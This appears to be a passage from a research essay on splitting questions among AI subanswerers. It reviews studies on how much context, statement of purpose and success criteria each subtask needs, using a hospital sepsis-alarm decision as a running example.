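None of the agents needed to know why they were moving the disks. The positions of the 20 disks contain everything about the earlier moves that can affect later ones, so a short description can replace a history of up to a million moves. The strategy determines one correct move from each position. It already includes the aim of getting the stack to the third peg, so an agent that also knew the aim would make the same move.

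Voting also depends on this, because it works only if the correct answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. If agents had to judge whether a false-alarm rate was acceptable without knowing the hospital's purpose, more votes would only show which guess about the purpose was most common.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the size of each step in advance, because they wanted to test whether agents could follow clear instructions, not whether they could work out what to do. The hard part of the decomposition was therefore done before the first agent started. The run repeated the same strategy in more than three million prompts, for a puzzle that a short computer program can solve. It did not save total work, but no agent had to read more than a short prompt. How widely the method applies depends on how many real tasks have a state that fits in a few lines and a rule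 that settles the next step. Bookkeeping comes close to meeting both conditions, but the hospital's decision about its alarm does not.

### Short excerpts from long reviews

Ought (2018) looked for similarly "small, mostly context-free pieces" in ordinary reasoning. Two of its experiments tested whether people could judge such pieces of reasoning about a written review.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. One expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step,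 and a claim passed only if all of its steps did.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the full argument was split among judges, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for 69% accuracy overall. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%. In addition, the claims were written by Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. The result is weak evidence that judging isolated steps can work at all.

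One mistake was accepting the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, as other remarks in the review made clear, including one that a character had graduated from college. A judge checking quotations saw at most 200 characters of support and 200 of rebuttal, while a whole review could run to 5,000. Sometimes a rebuttal of 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the correction was spread through the whole review and no short quotation could convey it.

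Under one of the settings, judges also rejected 12 true claims, and Ought attributed six of these errors partly to evidence that was too ambiguous or indirect for a small argument. A reviewer may, for example, show over two paragraphs that a film is good without ever saying so, and no single sentence then proves much. Besides lacking context, judges overlooked gaps in the arguments. Under the same setting, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Seeing more of the review might or might not have helped them notice.

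Ought had tried a harder version with album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge who could read at most 650 characters, about 100 words, had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to mislead, offered different answers. Neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge with the same 650-character limit and two experts of their own.

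Judges had to ask for the missing context, and each request created another judge who also lacked it. Ought's two-month exercise with this game was still unfinished after 42 subquestions. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts agreed on one branch to explore and conceded the rest, much as the opponent in a formal debate points to a single step. By late 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

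Yet most of these subquestions pass the purpose-free test. Whether the activists in a film are at high school doesn't depend on why anyone asks. The judges also had a clear task, to estimate the probability that a claim was true, but they lacked background. A subquestion can therefore be purpose-free and still need a long brief, so the exceptions to the first premise weaken the argument about how much work briefing takes less than they first seem to.

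### How many words a claim needs

Researchers who automate fact-checking have measured how much background a claim needs. Their systems split a long text into short claims and check each one separately, but a checker can't verify "She won a medal in 1986" without knowing who she is.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, asked 28 people to rewrite sentences from Wikipedia so that each kept its meaning when read alone. About 30% of the sentences needed no edits and 60% needed some. About 10% could not be fixed with small changes, usually because they were part of a story or depended on the sentences just before them. The human rewrites were on average about 23% longer than the originals. This adds little to what a checker reads, but writers took about four minutes per sentence, so preparing the claims could easily take longer than reading them.

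These figures are probably close to a best case. Choi and colleagues selected the sentences so that about 90% would be fixable, and they chose Wikipedia after a pilot in which news and fiction proved much harder. Within Wikipedia, medical and mathematical articles were harder than those on popular subjects. A sentence from the minutes of a hospital meeting may be closer in difficulty to fiction than to Wikipedia.

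Their definition also doesn't require a rewritten sentence to keep the answer that the original gave in context, which matters for subquestions. If Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon replies that its best result was losing the 2018 final, he has told her that it hasn't. The rewritten sentence keeps the fact about the final, but it doesn't have to keep the "no". A checker could confirm that the sentence is true without being able to tell whether it answers the question.

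Extra words can also do harm. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim should have just enough detail to identify what it is about. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify the right person. Adding her date of birth and her club makes the claim harder to confirm, because a document that supports the main point may not mention either. They used an automatic checker to test several ways of rewriting 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else.

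| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Light rewrite | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| "Molecular" rewrite | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

The first two or three words produced most of the improvement, and the next five or six added little to overall accuracy. Even the best version caught fewer than four in ten of the unsupported claims, so a checker can know which person a claim is about and still approve a falsehood. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett found that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims, depending on the method, included unnecessary added detail that could make a checker reject a correct main point.

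Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose a test very similar to the purpose-free one. They count missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict. They write a second version of a claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the verdicts. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" passes even though it doesn't name the court, because only one court could be meant. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but it may fail if Smith was talking only about electric vehicles and opposes regulation elsewhere.

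They applied the test to claims that four automatic methods had extracted from a chatbot's answers. Between 84% and 90% of the claims lacked some available context. Adding it changed the verdict for only about 12% to 13%, and part of that may be noise from running two separate searches. In another 7% to 10% of cases, the claim passed both with and without the context, but the evidence for the shorter version did not support the fuller one. For example, a checker might confirm that someone named Miller "has been described as an architect" by finding a designer of buildings, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy.

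Most missing context therefore made no difference to the verdict. The figures cover only the context still missing after the methods had tried to add what each claim needed. The test also requires someone to write the full version of every claim tested, which is the work a short brief is meant to avoid. It could still be worth running on a sample, to find out which kinds of subquestion can be sent with less context.

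More recent systems try to keep the context without letting it interfere with checking. Liu and colleagues store a claim as a core statement with separate qualifiers for time, place and other conditions. The checker marks each part separately, so a correct population figure still gets credit when the year is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, their scores differed from human scores by 4% to 10% less than those of a method that kept each claim whole, a modest gain. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the parts short but compares the evidence found for them with the whole claim. That helps when splitting has distorted the meaning, but it doesn't solve cases where evidence seems to support a claim until hidden context shows that it doesn't, as with Ebert's "kids".

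All of this suggests that, at least for factual claims, a subanswerer often needs only a few well-chosen words of context rather than a large share of the whole problem. But the people or models who chose those words could see the surrounding text, and a claim about a footballer can go wrong in far fewer ways than a judgment about a hospital ward.

### When knowing the purpose makes the answer worse

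There is also a case for withholding the purpose even when stating it would take no extra work. A subanswerer who knows that the hospital's directors want to buy the alarm may, perhaps without noticing, count false alerts in the way that makes the alarm look best. If the subquestion asks only for the count by patient, the subanswerer has no reason to favor either result.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this on a model from the Claude 1.3 generation in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. In one, it reasoned step by step in a single context. In another, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context. In a third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question or the other subquestions, and then used those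 answers to answer the original question.

To measure bias, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. They also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning to see whether its final answer changed. If the answer seldom changes, the model probably isn't relying on the reasoning it wrote, so checking that reasoning reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

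| Method | Accuracy | Points lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 | 33.6% |

Splitting the question protected the model only when the user's suggestion was kept away from the subanswerers. In the middle row, where the subquestions shared one context, the suggestion did even more damage than it did to ordinary reasoning. Some of the effect remained even when the subanswerers didn't see the suggestion, perhaps because the model still saw the original question when it chose the subquestions and combined the answers.

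Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with step-by-step reasoning. This may be partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that couldn't be answered without more context, then repeated them without fixing them. The experiment removed everything in the original question at once, including the purpose, the background and the misleading suggestion, so it can't show how much accuracy was lost by removing each, or whether adding a sentence of purpose would have brought back any of the bias. A user's guess at the answer is also a cruder influence than a statement of what the answer is for.

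Later evidence shows that withholding the purpose can do harm. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the raters who received subtasks about gardening advice could not be biased by the purpose, but they also had no reason to look for deception.

A brief can often avoid both problems by giving the purpose without the hoped-for answer. "The hospital is deciding whether to adopt this alarm" helps a subanswerer see what matters, while "the directors are keen to adopt it" mostly adds pressure. Similarly, a subanswerer who counts the false alerts needs the counting rule but not the pass mark, and may count more honestly without knowing that the alarm fails at more than five false alerts per true alert. A subanswerer who decides whether the rate is acceptable needs that limit, or enough information about the hospital to work one out.

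## How short a summary of intent can be

A subanswerer who has to judge whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable needs only some of the information in the hospital's 100,000 words of records. Somebody who has read more of them can write an intent summary, a short statement of purpose and criteria that replaces the full context. The summary is sufficient if it leads the subanswerer to the same answer as the full context would. For example, if the hospital has firmly decided to accept at most five false alerts per true one, the subanswerer needs only that fact to judge an alarm that gives six. If summaries this short were usually sufficient, briefing would take little work, however many subquestions there were.

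### What a summary loses

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, worked out what an answerer loses by reading a message instead of the history behind it. The loss is the information that the history still holds about the right answer after the answerer has read the message. If Y is the right answer, H the history and M the message, the loss is

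I(Y; H | M)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". If the loss is zero, someone who has read the message learns nothing more about the answer from the history.

The formula applies to answerers who state probabilities, make the best possible use of what they read, and are penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. Suppose the hospital's records would settle whether the false-alarm rate is acceptable, and yes and no look equally likely beforehand. A summary that leaves the odds even loses one bit, which is all the information the records contain on this question. A summary that justifies 80% confidence loses about 0.7 bits, and one that states the hospital's limit loses nothing.

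Zero loss is a stricter standard than reaching the same answer. If someone who read the records would be 95% sure that the rate is acceptable, and someone who read only the summary would be 70% sure, both would say yes, but the summary has still lost information. The summary is enough for a yes-or-no answer, but not for a hospital that would run a costly trial unless it was at least 90% sure.

When each subanswerer condenses a brief for the next, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each stage, none of which can be negative. But the formula does not include the message's length, and a short message can lose almost nothing that matters even when a longer one loses nearly everything.

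Ao and colleagues tested this with relays of AI agents on multiple-choice exam questions. Only the first agent saw the question, and each later agent saw only the message from the one before. On 50 questions, relays of three agents answered 58.1% correctly when the agents passed on paragraphs of prose, and 75.2% when they passed on only four numbers, the first agent's probabilities for the four options. The comparison was uneven because the numbers contained the first agent's answer, while the first agent in the prose relay was told not to give one. Still, the four numbers conveyed more of what the last agent needed than several paragraphs did. On a larger set of 200 questions, a single agent that read the question scored 90.7%, while a prose relay of five agents scored 22.5%, no better than guessing.

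### When a reader does better with less

If a summary can't add information, it seems that an agent should never do better with a summary than with the full context. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this as an argument against splitting work among agents. A reader with the full context could reach any conclusion available from a summary by first writing the same summary and then reasoning from it, so the best possible error rate with the full context is no higher than with the summary. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing evidence cannot increase the information it contains about the thing it is evidence for.

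The argument depends on what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", which means that a single agent uses a fact buried in a long context as well as it would use the same fact in a short one. *PACE* (2026), another paper on teams of agents, points out that the comparison also has to hold the total amount of reasoning constant, because a team that thinks for longer may win for that reason alone.

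When the contexts are short and the budgets equal, the evidence mostly supports the argument. Tran and Kiela tested single agents and five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. When each single agent or team had 1,000 tokens for reasoning, single agents averaged 41.8% correct, and teams whose members passed messages down a line averaged 37.9%. Teams that debated did better than the message-passing teams, and with 5,000 tokens they almost matched the single agents.

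Tran and Kiela then made the text harder to use. When they replaced 70% of it with random tokens, the team did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it. So a summary is not always worthwhile even when the context is full of distractions, at least for the one model tested.

The premise fails at a more basic level for a human checker, because the theorem compares a summary with a full context that somebody reads, and a checker with 15 minutes can't read the hospital's records. A summary that loses half a bit of information is much more useful to that checker than 100,000 words they have no time to read.

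*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain from a summary as the amount of context it removes minus β times the needed information it loses. The factor β is larger for more capable models, which are less affected by clutter and so gain less from a clean context. The paper also defines the minimum length of a sufficient summary as the length of the shortest one that loses no needed information.

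How short a summary can be depends on the task. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one agent finds an object and another uses it, so the second needs little more than the object's location. In WorkBench, which simulates office software, later steps need exact record numbers, times and email addresses from earlier ones. Yu and colleagues compared agents that received summaries with a single agent that did the same subtasks in the same order but kept its whole context.

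| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | An object's location | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Office tasks | Exact earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans that must meet firm constraints | Most of the itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

On tasks where a few words were enough, summaries raised every model's success rate, though they helped the strongest model least. On tasks where the next agent needed many details, summaries lowered the strongest model's success rate by up to 23 percentage points. Yu and colleagues estimated how long a sufficient summary would be from the way each task works, rather than measuring it, so the pattern supports their theory only loosely.

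They also deliberately removed needed information. Without the object's location and state, success on the household tasks fell by only 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 for the strongest. The second agent could probably look for the object on its own. Leaving something out of a brief therefore does less harm if the recipient can find it.

A summary that is enough for one subanswerer may not be enough for the next. Someone judging whether six false alerts per true one is acceptable needs only the summary "At most five false alerts per true one." But if that person questions the limit and asks a colleague how many alerts the night shift can handle, the summary doesn't help the colleague.

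### How long a note should be

Anchan and Sen, whose bookkeeping relay beat a single agent, built a model to calculate when a handoff improves the chance of success and how much to write in the summary. In the model, a task is a chain of steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step adds text to the agent's context, and the more text there is, the more likely an error becomes. A fresh agent that starts from a summary has a short context, but each handoff can introduce errors too, so splitting the task helps only when it avoids more errors than it adds.

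They measure risk as minus the natural logarithm of the chance of success, so the risks of successive steps can be added. Small risks are close to the probability of failure, so a risk of 0.02 is about a 2% chance of failing. In their illustration, the task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400, and a summary takes 300. Each step has a risk of 0.002, plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while a single agent's per-step failure rate reaches 5% by the 22nd step and 19% by the 100th.

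Suppose a fresh agent takes over after every step. At step t, the single agent is carrying 400(t − 1) tokens from earlier steps, while the fresh agent has only a 300-token summary. This lowers the fresh agent's risk by 0.000005 × (400(t − 1) − 300). The average reduction over all the handoffs in a task of L steps is 0.001L − 0.0015. If each handoff loses 0.02, splitting does better when 0.001L is more than 0.0215, so from 22 steps onwards. If each handoff loses 0.05, splitting does better from 52 steps onwards. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

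Agents also don't need to hand over after every step. With a loss of 0.02, the model's best arrangement gives each agent four or five steps, which reduces the number of handoffs without letting any context grow very long.

A longer summary should lose less, but the agent has to carry it. The rule is to lengthen the summary until a further token saves no more than it costs to carry. If h(s) is the handoff loss with a summary of s tokens, and λ is the risk that each token of context adds to a step, the best length for an agent that does one step satisfies

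−h′(s) = λ

In the illustration, 100 extra tokens add 0.0005 to the risk, so they are worth including if they prevent more than one failure in 2,000. An agent that does five steps carries the summary through all five, which multiplies the added risk by five.

The rule assumes that the loss falls smoothly as the summary grows. Anchan and Sen point out that a summary may be useless until it is long enough to include one key fact. In that case, a writer who stops at the first token that doesn't reduce the loss will stop too early. This may be common with statements of purpose, where a partial explanation can be no more useful than none.

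The bookkeeping experiment provides measured values for the rule. For each of 100 lists of transactions, an agent processed the first twelve and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one that began with a handoff note. It made errors on 5.2% of the scored transactions when it continued from the full history, and fewer when it started from a note, even the shortest one. Some of that improvement came from the shorter context, so Anchan and Sen used error rates from separate runs to adjust for it and estimate how much information the notes had lost.

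| Average length of note | Errors per transaction | Estimated loss per handoff | Loss avoided per added token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 tokens | 3.2% | 0.077 | |
| 183 tokens | 2.0% | 0.036 | 0.00089 |
| 255 tokens | 1.8% | 0.015 | 0.00029 |

A longer note helps only if it reduces these losses by more than the risk its extra tokens add. Each token of context added about 0.000008 to the risk of a transaction, or 0.00004 over the five transactions that an agent handled. Lengthening the note from 137 to 183 tokens reduced the loss by about 22 times the added risk, and lengthening it from 183 to 255 reduced the loss by about seven times the added risk. So the longest note was still better than the shorter ones, and a slightly longer one might have been better still. However, the remaining loss was only 0.015, so even if more text had removed all of it, adding more than 375 tokens would have increased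 the risk by more than it reduced the loss.

The estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the loss with the middle note, −0.10 to 0.18, includes zero. More than a quarter of that loss came from one note out of 100, which failed to pass on the right balance. Without that failure, the last increase in length would have saved about four times as much as it added, instead of seven. The calculation also leaves out the work of writing the notes.

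Anchan and Sen then used the middle setting in the relay itself. A list counted as a success if every transaction except percentage fees was right and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. The relay did better on this test, as it had on the separate test of getting the final balance right.

| Transactions | Single agent | Relay with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 69% |
| 50 | 6% | 24% |
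| 100 | 0% | 11% |

The researchers calculated success rates of 61%, 27% and 7% for the relay using only the error rates and handoff loss they had measured separately, and all three were within nine percentage points of the actual results. However, they tested only one small model, and only on lists long enough that they expected the relay to win.

The notes mostly recorded the state of the task. They did not have to explain its purpose, because every fresh agent also received the full original instructions, which were only about 200 tokens long. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can summarize what has happened so far, but weak evidence that it can summarize the purpose of the task.

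The same caution applies to *TeamGym* (2026), a test environment for teams of AI agents that hold different pieces of information. On 29 legal cases, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 brought no further improvement. About 100 words per message were enough, but the agents were mainly exchanging facts.

### A criterion 63,000 tokens away

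An agent with the full context can also lose track of what counts as an answer, as Anchan and Sen found in a pilot study with the same model. They began the context with an instruction to end the response with the answer on a separate line in a fixed format. After the instruction, they placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose and then an arithmetic problem. They ran each of 100 problems twice at every length.

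Every response had the required line when there was no prose in between, but 25.5% lacked it when there were 63,000 tokens in between. The share of wrong answers rose only slightly, from 5.5% to 6.0%. Of the 51 responses without the line, 47 contained the right number, but a program that looked for the line would have rejected all 51.

The context contained the acceptance criterion word for word, but the model often failed to apply it. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the problem would prevent many of these failures, although they did not test this. If they are right, stating the criterion can help even a subanswerer who already has it in the context. The irrelevant prose makes this an artificial case, and a larger model might apply the instruction without a reminder, but restating a criterion takes only a few words.

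### Officers with a written intent

There is far less evidence on summaries of purpose. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) required an AI agent that delegated research to explain in each brief why the subtask mattered and what was already known. They report that helpers given only an instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts the lead agent had already confirmed. They combined the fuller briefs with several other changes and further training, so their results cannot show how much stating the purpose contributed.

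Armies have tried to convey purpose briefly for much longer. In the early 19th century, the German army began to rely on subordinates' own judgment because its leaders expected battle to upset any plan. The US Army added "commander's intent" to its doctrine in 1982. Its 1993 manual defined this as a concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Under the manual, officers two levels down had to understand the statement, which was meant to guide them even when the plan no longer applied.

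In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods tested how well this worked in four US battalions. Each battalion commander received an order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander.

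The company commanders then faced two unforeseen events. In one, they could no longer carry out their assigned task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, they had finished the task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the statement of intent contained enough information to help. The battalion commanders said what they would want each company to do, then compared this with what the company commanders had decided.

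The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the same decision by coincidence. In three others, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the reasoning seemed broadly right. Excluding these six leaves 11 matches out of 32, or 34%.

The figure does not measure how much information the statements lost. The company commanders also had the whole battalion order, with its maps and annexes, and had discussed their plans with its author. There was no comparison group without a statement of intent. Some officers misunderstood the tactics, refused to act without more information, or used a term such as "delay" differently from their commander. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement, while those who succeeded did. The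 statement may have helped the officers who used it, or better officers may have been more likely to consult it. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, with no clear effect on agreement, so long acquaintance was no obvious substitute for the statement.

A longer statement of intent is not necessarily more useful. Gary Klein collected 97 statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. One brigade commander wrote a long statement mostly about method, specifying which unit should take which hill and where the artillery should fire. When a battalion commander later asked what his unit's mission was, the brigade commander pointed to one task and added that another unit could not get through unless the battalion succeeded. The battalion commander then knew what to protect if everything else changed, which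 had been hard to find among the details of the written statement.

Even a well-written statement of intent can fail in a case its writer did not foresee. Subordinates hardly need to know the intent while events follow the plan, because they can follow their orders. They need it when the plan breaks down, but by then the situation the writer had in mind no longer exists. Writers decide what to include by imagining what might happen, and they leave out facts that would make no difference in any case they imagine.

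A summary can have a low average loss and still fail in rare cases. If it loses nothing in 99 cases out of 100 and a full bit in the other, I(Y; H | M) is only 0.01 bits, but the subanswerer has to guess in that one case. A statement of purpose usually covers more of these rare cases than an equally long list of rules, because the subanswerer can work out what the purpose requires in a new situation. But the subanswerer may still need facts that are in neither the purpose nor the rules.

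### Sixty words for the hospital

An intent summary for the subquestion "Is that false-alarm rate acceptable?" might be:

> The hospital is deciding whether to adopt this sepsis alarm. The aim is to catch cases that night staff now miss, without pulling nurses away from other patients. Two nurses cover each ward at night and can spare time for about two false alerts a shift. An answer is good enough when more work could not change the hospital's decision.

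The summary is 60 words long. If every subquestion needed a brief of only that length, the briefs would add little to the reading of the hospital's 100,000 words. Three rounds of four-way splitting would bring every part under 2,000 words, and the 64 subanswerers at the bottom would read about 105,000 words in total, 5% more than the original. With 500-word briefs, getting under the same limit took four rounds, and the subanswerers at the bottom read 2.7 times as many words as the original.

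The summary settles some questions that it does not mention. Suppose a study of the alarm counts an alert as true even if doctors had already started antibiotics. The hospital wants to catch cases that staff miss, so the subanswerer can tell that such alerts should not count as a benefit. If four in ten of the true alerts came that late, the hospital would get ten false alerts for every useful one, rather than six. The subanswerer can also tell from the summary's last sentence when to stop. If the wards would get between 0.5 and 1 false alerts a night, a more precise estimate would not affect the decision.

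Suppose that nearly all the false alerts come from the cancer ward, where treatment often causes fevers and abnormal blood counts. That ward gets five a night and the others almost none, so the alarm breaks the limit there and easily meets it everywhere else. A reader can't tell from the summary whether that is acceptable. That depends on whether the hospital can leave the cancer ward out. The minutes of a meeting with the supplier show that it can't, because the contract covers the whole hospital or nothing. The summary's writer had read those minutes but left the contract out because nobody was thinking about individual wards at the time. Including it would have taken about ten words, but the records contain hundreds of facts like that, and the writer had no reason to choose this one until the false alerts turned up on one ward.

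## Success criteria inherited from the parent question

A subanswerer with the 60-word summary still has to work out what would make an answer good enough. Whoever splits the question can work this out instead and send each subanswerer a test that its answer must pass. A subquestion inherits its criterion when this test is derived from the parent question's criterion. In the best case, the subanswerer then needs no description of the parent question.

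Criteria can pass down in several forms:

- Copying puts the root criterion into every brief. All the hospital's subanswerers learn that it wants to catch cases the night staff miss without pulling nurses away from other patients.
- Deriving gives each part a criterion of its own, such as "at most five false alerts per true one".
- A fixed rule applies the same test at every level, such as "give a source for every figure".

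Copying the parent question's criterion into every subquestion takes the least thought, but each subanswerer then has to work out what it means for one part. Wu and colleagues, whose model summarised novels piece by piece, tried this in a side experiment. At every step they added a question about the book and told the model to answer it or else summarise whatever was relevant. They judged that the final texts correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The added question was short, but they had to process the whole book again for each new question, whereas one ordinary summary can serve any number of questions. Copying the purpose into every part can therefore add a lot of work even when it adds little reading, because it makes the answers harder to reuse.

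### When passing every part is enough

A set of derived criteria is sound if the whole passes the root test whenever every part passes its own. Some sound criteria are very short. Suppose that an organisation asks the same kind of root question many times and needs the answer to be right 95% of the time. Each answer depends on 20 subanswers, and one mistake spoils it. If errors are independent and each subanswer is right with probability p, then

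p^20 = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.9974

If errors are independent, each subanswer must be right about 99.74% of the time. Errors may not be independent, since several subanswerers could rely on the same misleading document. But the chance that at least one subanswer is wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Dividing the 5% allowance equally gives each subanswer a 0.25% chance of error, so 99.75% accuracy is enough even if errors are related, and this raises the requirement by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

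The shares need not be equal. Eighteen routine lookups with an allowance of 0.1% each would use 1.8%, leaving 1.6% for each of two difficult judgments. A subanswerer that splits the work again can divide its own allowance in the same way, so the brief at every level needs only one number.

The person who derived that number had to understand the whole problem. They had to know that the answer depends on all 20 parts, that an error in any part makes the answer wrong, and that there are no other parts. If they missed a part, the root answer could be wrong most of the time even if every subanswerer met the criterion.

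A success criterion that takes only a few words to state can still take a lot of work to check. To be 95% confident that a subanswerer is right at least 99.75% of the time, a checker would have to examine about 1,200 of its answers without finding an error. For the root criterion of 95%, 59 error-free root answers would be enough. Splitting the criterion therefore makes checking much harder, unless the checker can avoid sampling by confirming each subanswer directly, for example by rerunning a calculation.

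### What the person who splits the question has to know

Engineers who write requirements for software have a method for deriving criteria, called goal refinement. They start with what a system is for and keep asking how to achieve it, until a single person, device or program can take responsibility for each subgoal. Van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), reviews this work, including a method called KAOS, and gives the condition that a finished refinement must satisfy:

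R, As, D ⊨ g

R stands for the set of requirements on the software, As for the assumptions about its surroundings, D for the known facts about the domain, and g for the goal. The symbol ⊨ means that the left side logically guarantees the right. The left side must also be free of contradictions, because contradictory premises guarantee any conclusion.

The formula shows why tests for the parts are rarely enough alone. Suppose the hospital's alarm must alert within a minute and a nurse must reach the patient within ten. Meeting both criteria leads to early treatment only if someone on duty at night can prescribe antibiotics. The person who wrote the criteria needs to know that, even though the people who test the alarm and time the nurses don't.

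Even a simple refinement of a goal into subgoals can have a gap. In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, a train on one stretch of track must eventually reach the next. This requires three subgoals: the signal ahead eventually changes to "go", a train with a "go" signal moves on, and the train stays where it is until it moves on. The third is easy to miss, but without it the signal might change after the train had gone somewhere else. Engineers can find such gaps by comparing a refinement with a library of patterns already proved complete, so they don't need a new proof each time. The same reasoning can shorten a brief, because a requirement that isn't used to prove any goal is irrelevant.

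Engineers who design systems from components also write assume–guarantee contracts, which guarantee what a component will do if an assumption about its surroundings holds. *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems* (Cimatti and Tonetta, 2014) uses the example of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The brakes must act within 10 time units of the pedal signal, assuming that the two copies of the signal agree and that there is never more than one fault. The designers split the system into a control unit and hydraulics, and the control unit into two interchangeable computers and a switch. Before anyone builds the parts, the paper's tool can check whether their contracts together ensure that the whole system meets its own contract.

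This lets a manufacturer hand subsystems to outside suppliers and still expect the pieces to fit, which is the use Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014) have in mind in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*. Engineers can also calculate some of the criteria. *Pacti* (2023) describes an operation called the quotient, which derives the specification of a missing part from those of the whole and the parts already settled. If the brakes have 10 time units and the hydraulics use six, the control unit gets four. The calculation works only if somebody can state the root criterion formally, which is hard for a hospital weighing nurses' time against missed cases.

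Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, studied systems in which each part has its own requirement and the whole needs all of them to be met. They showed that a set of contracts guarantees the overall requirement exactly when two conditions hold. Whatever one part assumes about another must follow from the other's own requirement, and the assumptions must not form a circle, leaving out any that could never fail. Suppose one subanswerer promises a low false-alarm rate as long as there are enough nurses to check borderline patients, and another promises enough nurses as long as the false-alarm rate is low. If the rate is high and there are too few nurses, neither assumption is true, so both contracts hold even though both promises have failed.

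They also simulated twelve controllers in a ring, each with a pump that partly fills a neighbour's tank. Some had to meet stricter requirements than others. Controllers in the same group planned together but had to allow for anything a neighbour outside the group might do within the assumed limits.

| How the controllers were grouped | Longest computing time for any group | Result |
|---|---|---|
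| Twelve groups of one | 0.34 seconds | Most groups fail |
| Three groups of four | 5.28 seconds | One group fails |
| Two groups of six | 27.28 seconds | Both succeed |
| One group of twelve | 161.89 seconds | Succeeds |
| Four groups, with boundaries at controllers that have looser requirements | 5.44 seconds | All succeed |

The finest split was the fastest to compute, but it left too many controllers with strict requirements exposed to neighbours they could not predict. The tailored grouping worked because only controllers with slack had neighbours outside their group. It took about a thirtieth of the time needed to solve the undivided problem, but somebody had to know which controllers affected each other and which had slack. A hospital needs the same kind of knowledge about its wards to split its question well.

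### How local tests can fail the hospital

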